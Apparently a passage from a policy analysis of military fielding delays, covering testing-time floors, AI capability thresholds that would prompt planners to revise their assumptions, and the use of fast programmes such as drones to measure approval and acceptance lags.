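| Accident delay | Share of newly fielded systems that commanders ground, and for how long |

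One fast programme proves little about the average speed-up, but it can disprove a floor, because a floor is a claim that nobody can go faster. The half-year floor would be wrong if a complicated weapon got through testing in three months in peacetime and its later failures were no worse than usual. The same result in a war, or for a copied design, should change only the floor for that situation.

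Better scores on AI benchmarks should change only the capability level. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reassess their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either event would be a reason to use the lag from a different column, but it would not show that factories, test ranges or commanders had become faster.

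The slowest programmes will supply evidence too late to be useful. If AI went from assistant to superhuman in four years, a ship begun at the start might still be in production, with no data yet on its acceptance. Guidance updates and small drones go through every stage in weeks or months, so analysts could measure several of them at each capability level. These measurements would mostly improve estimates of approval, training and acceptance times, because a drone's factory and test range are too different from a ship's to show how fast a shipyard could work.
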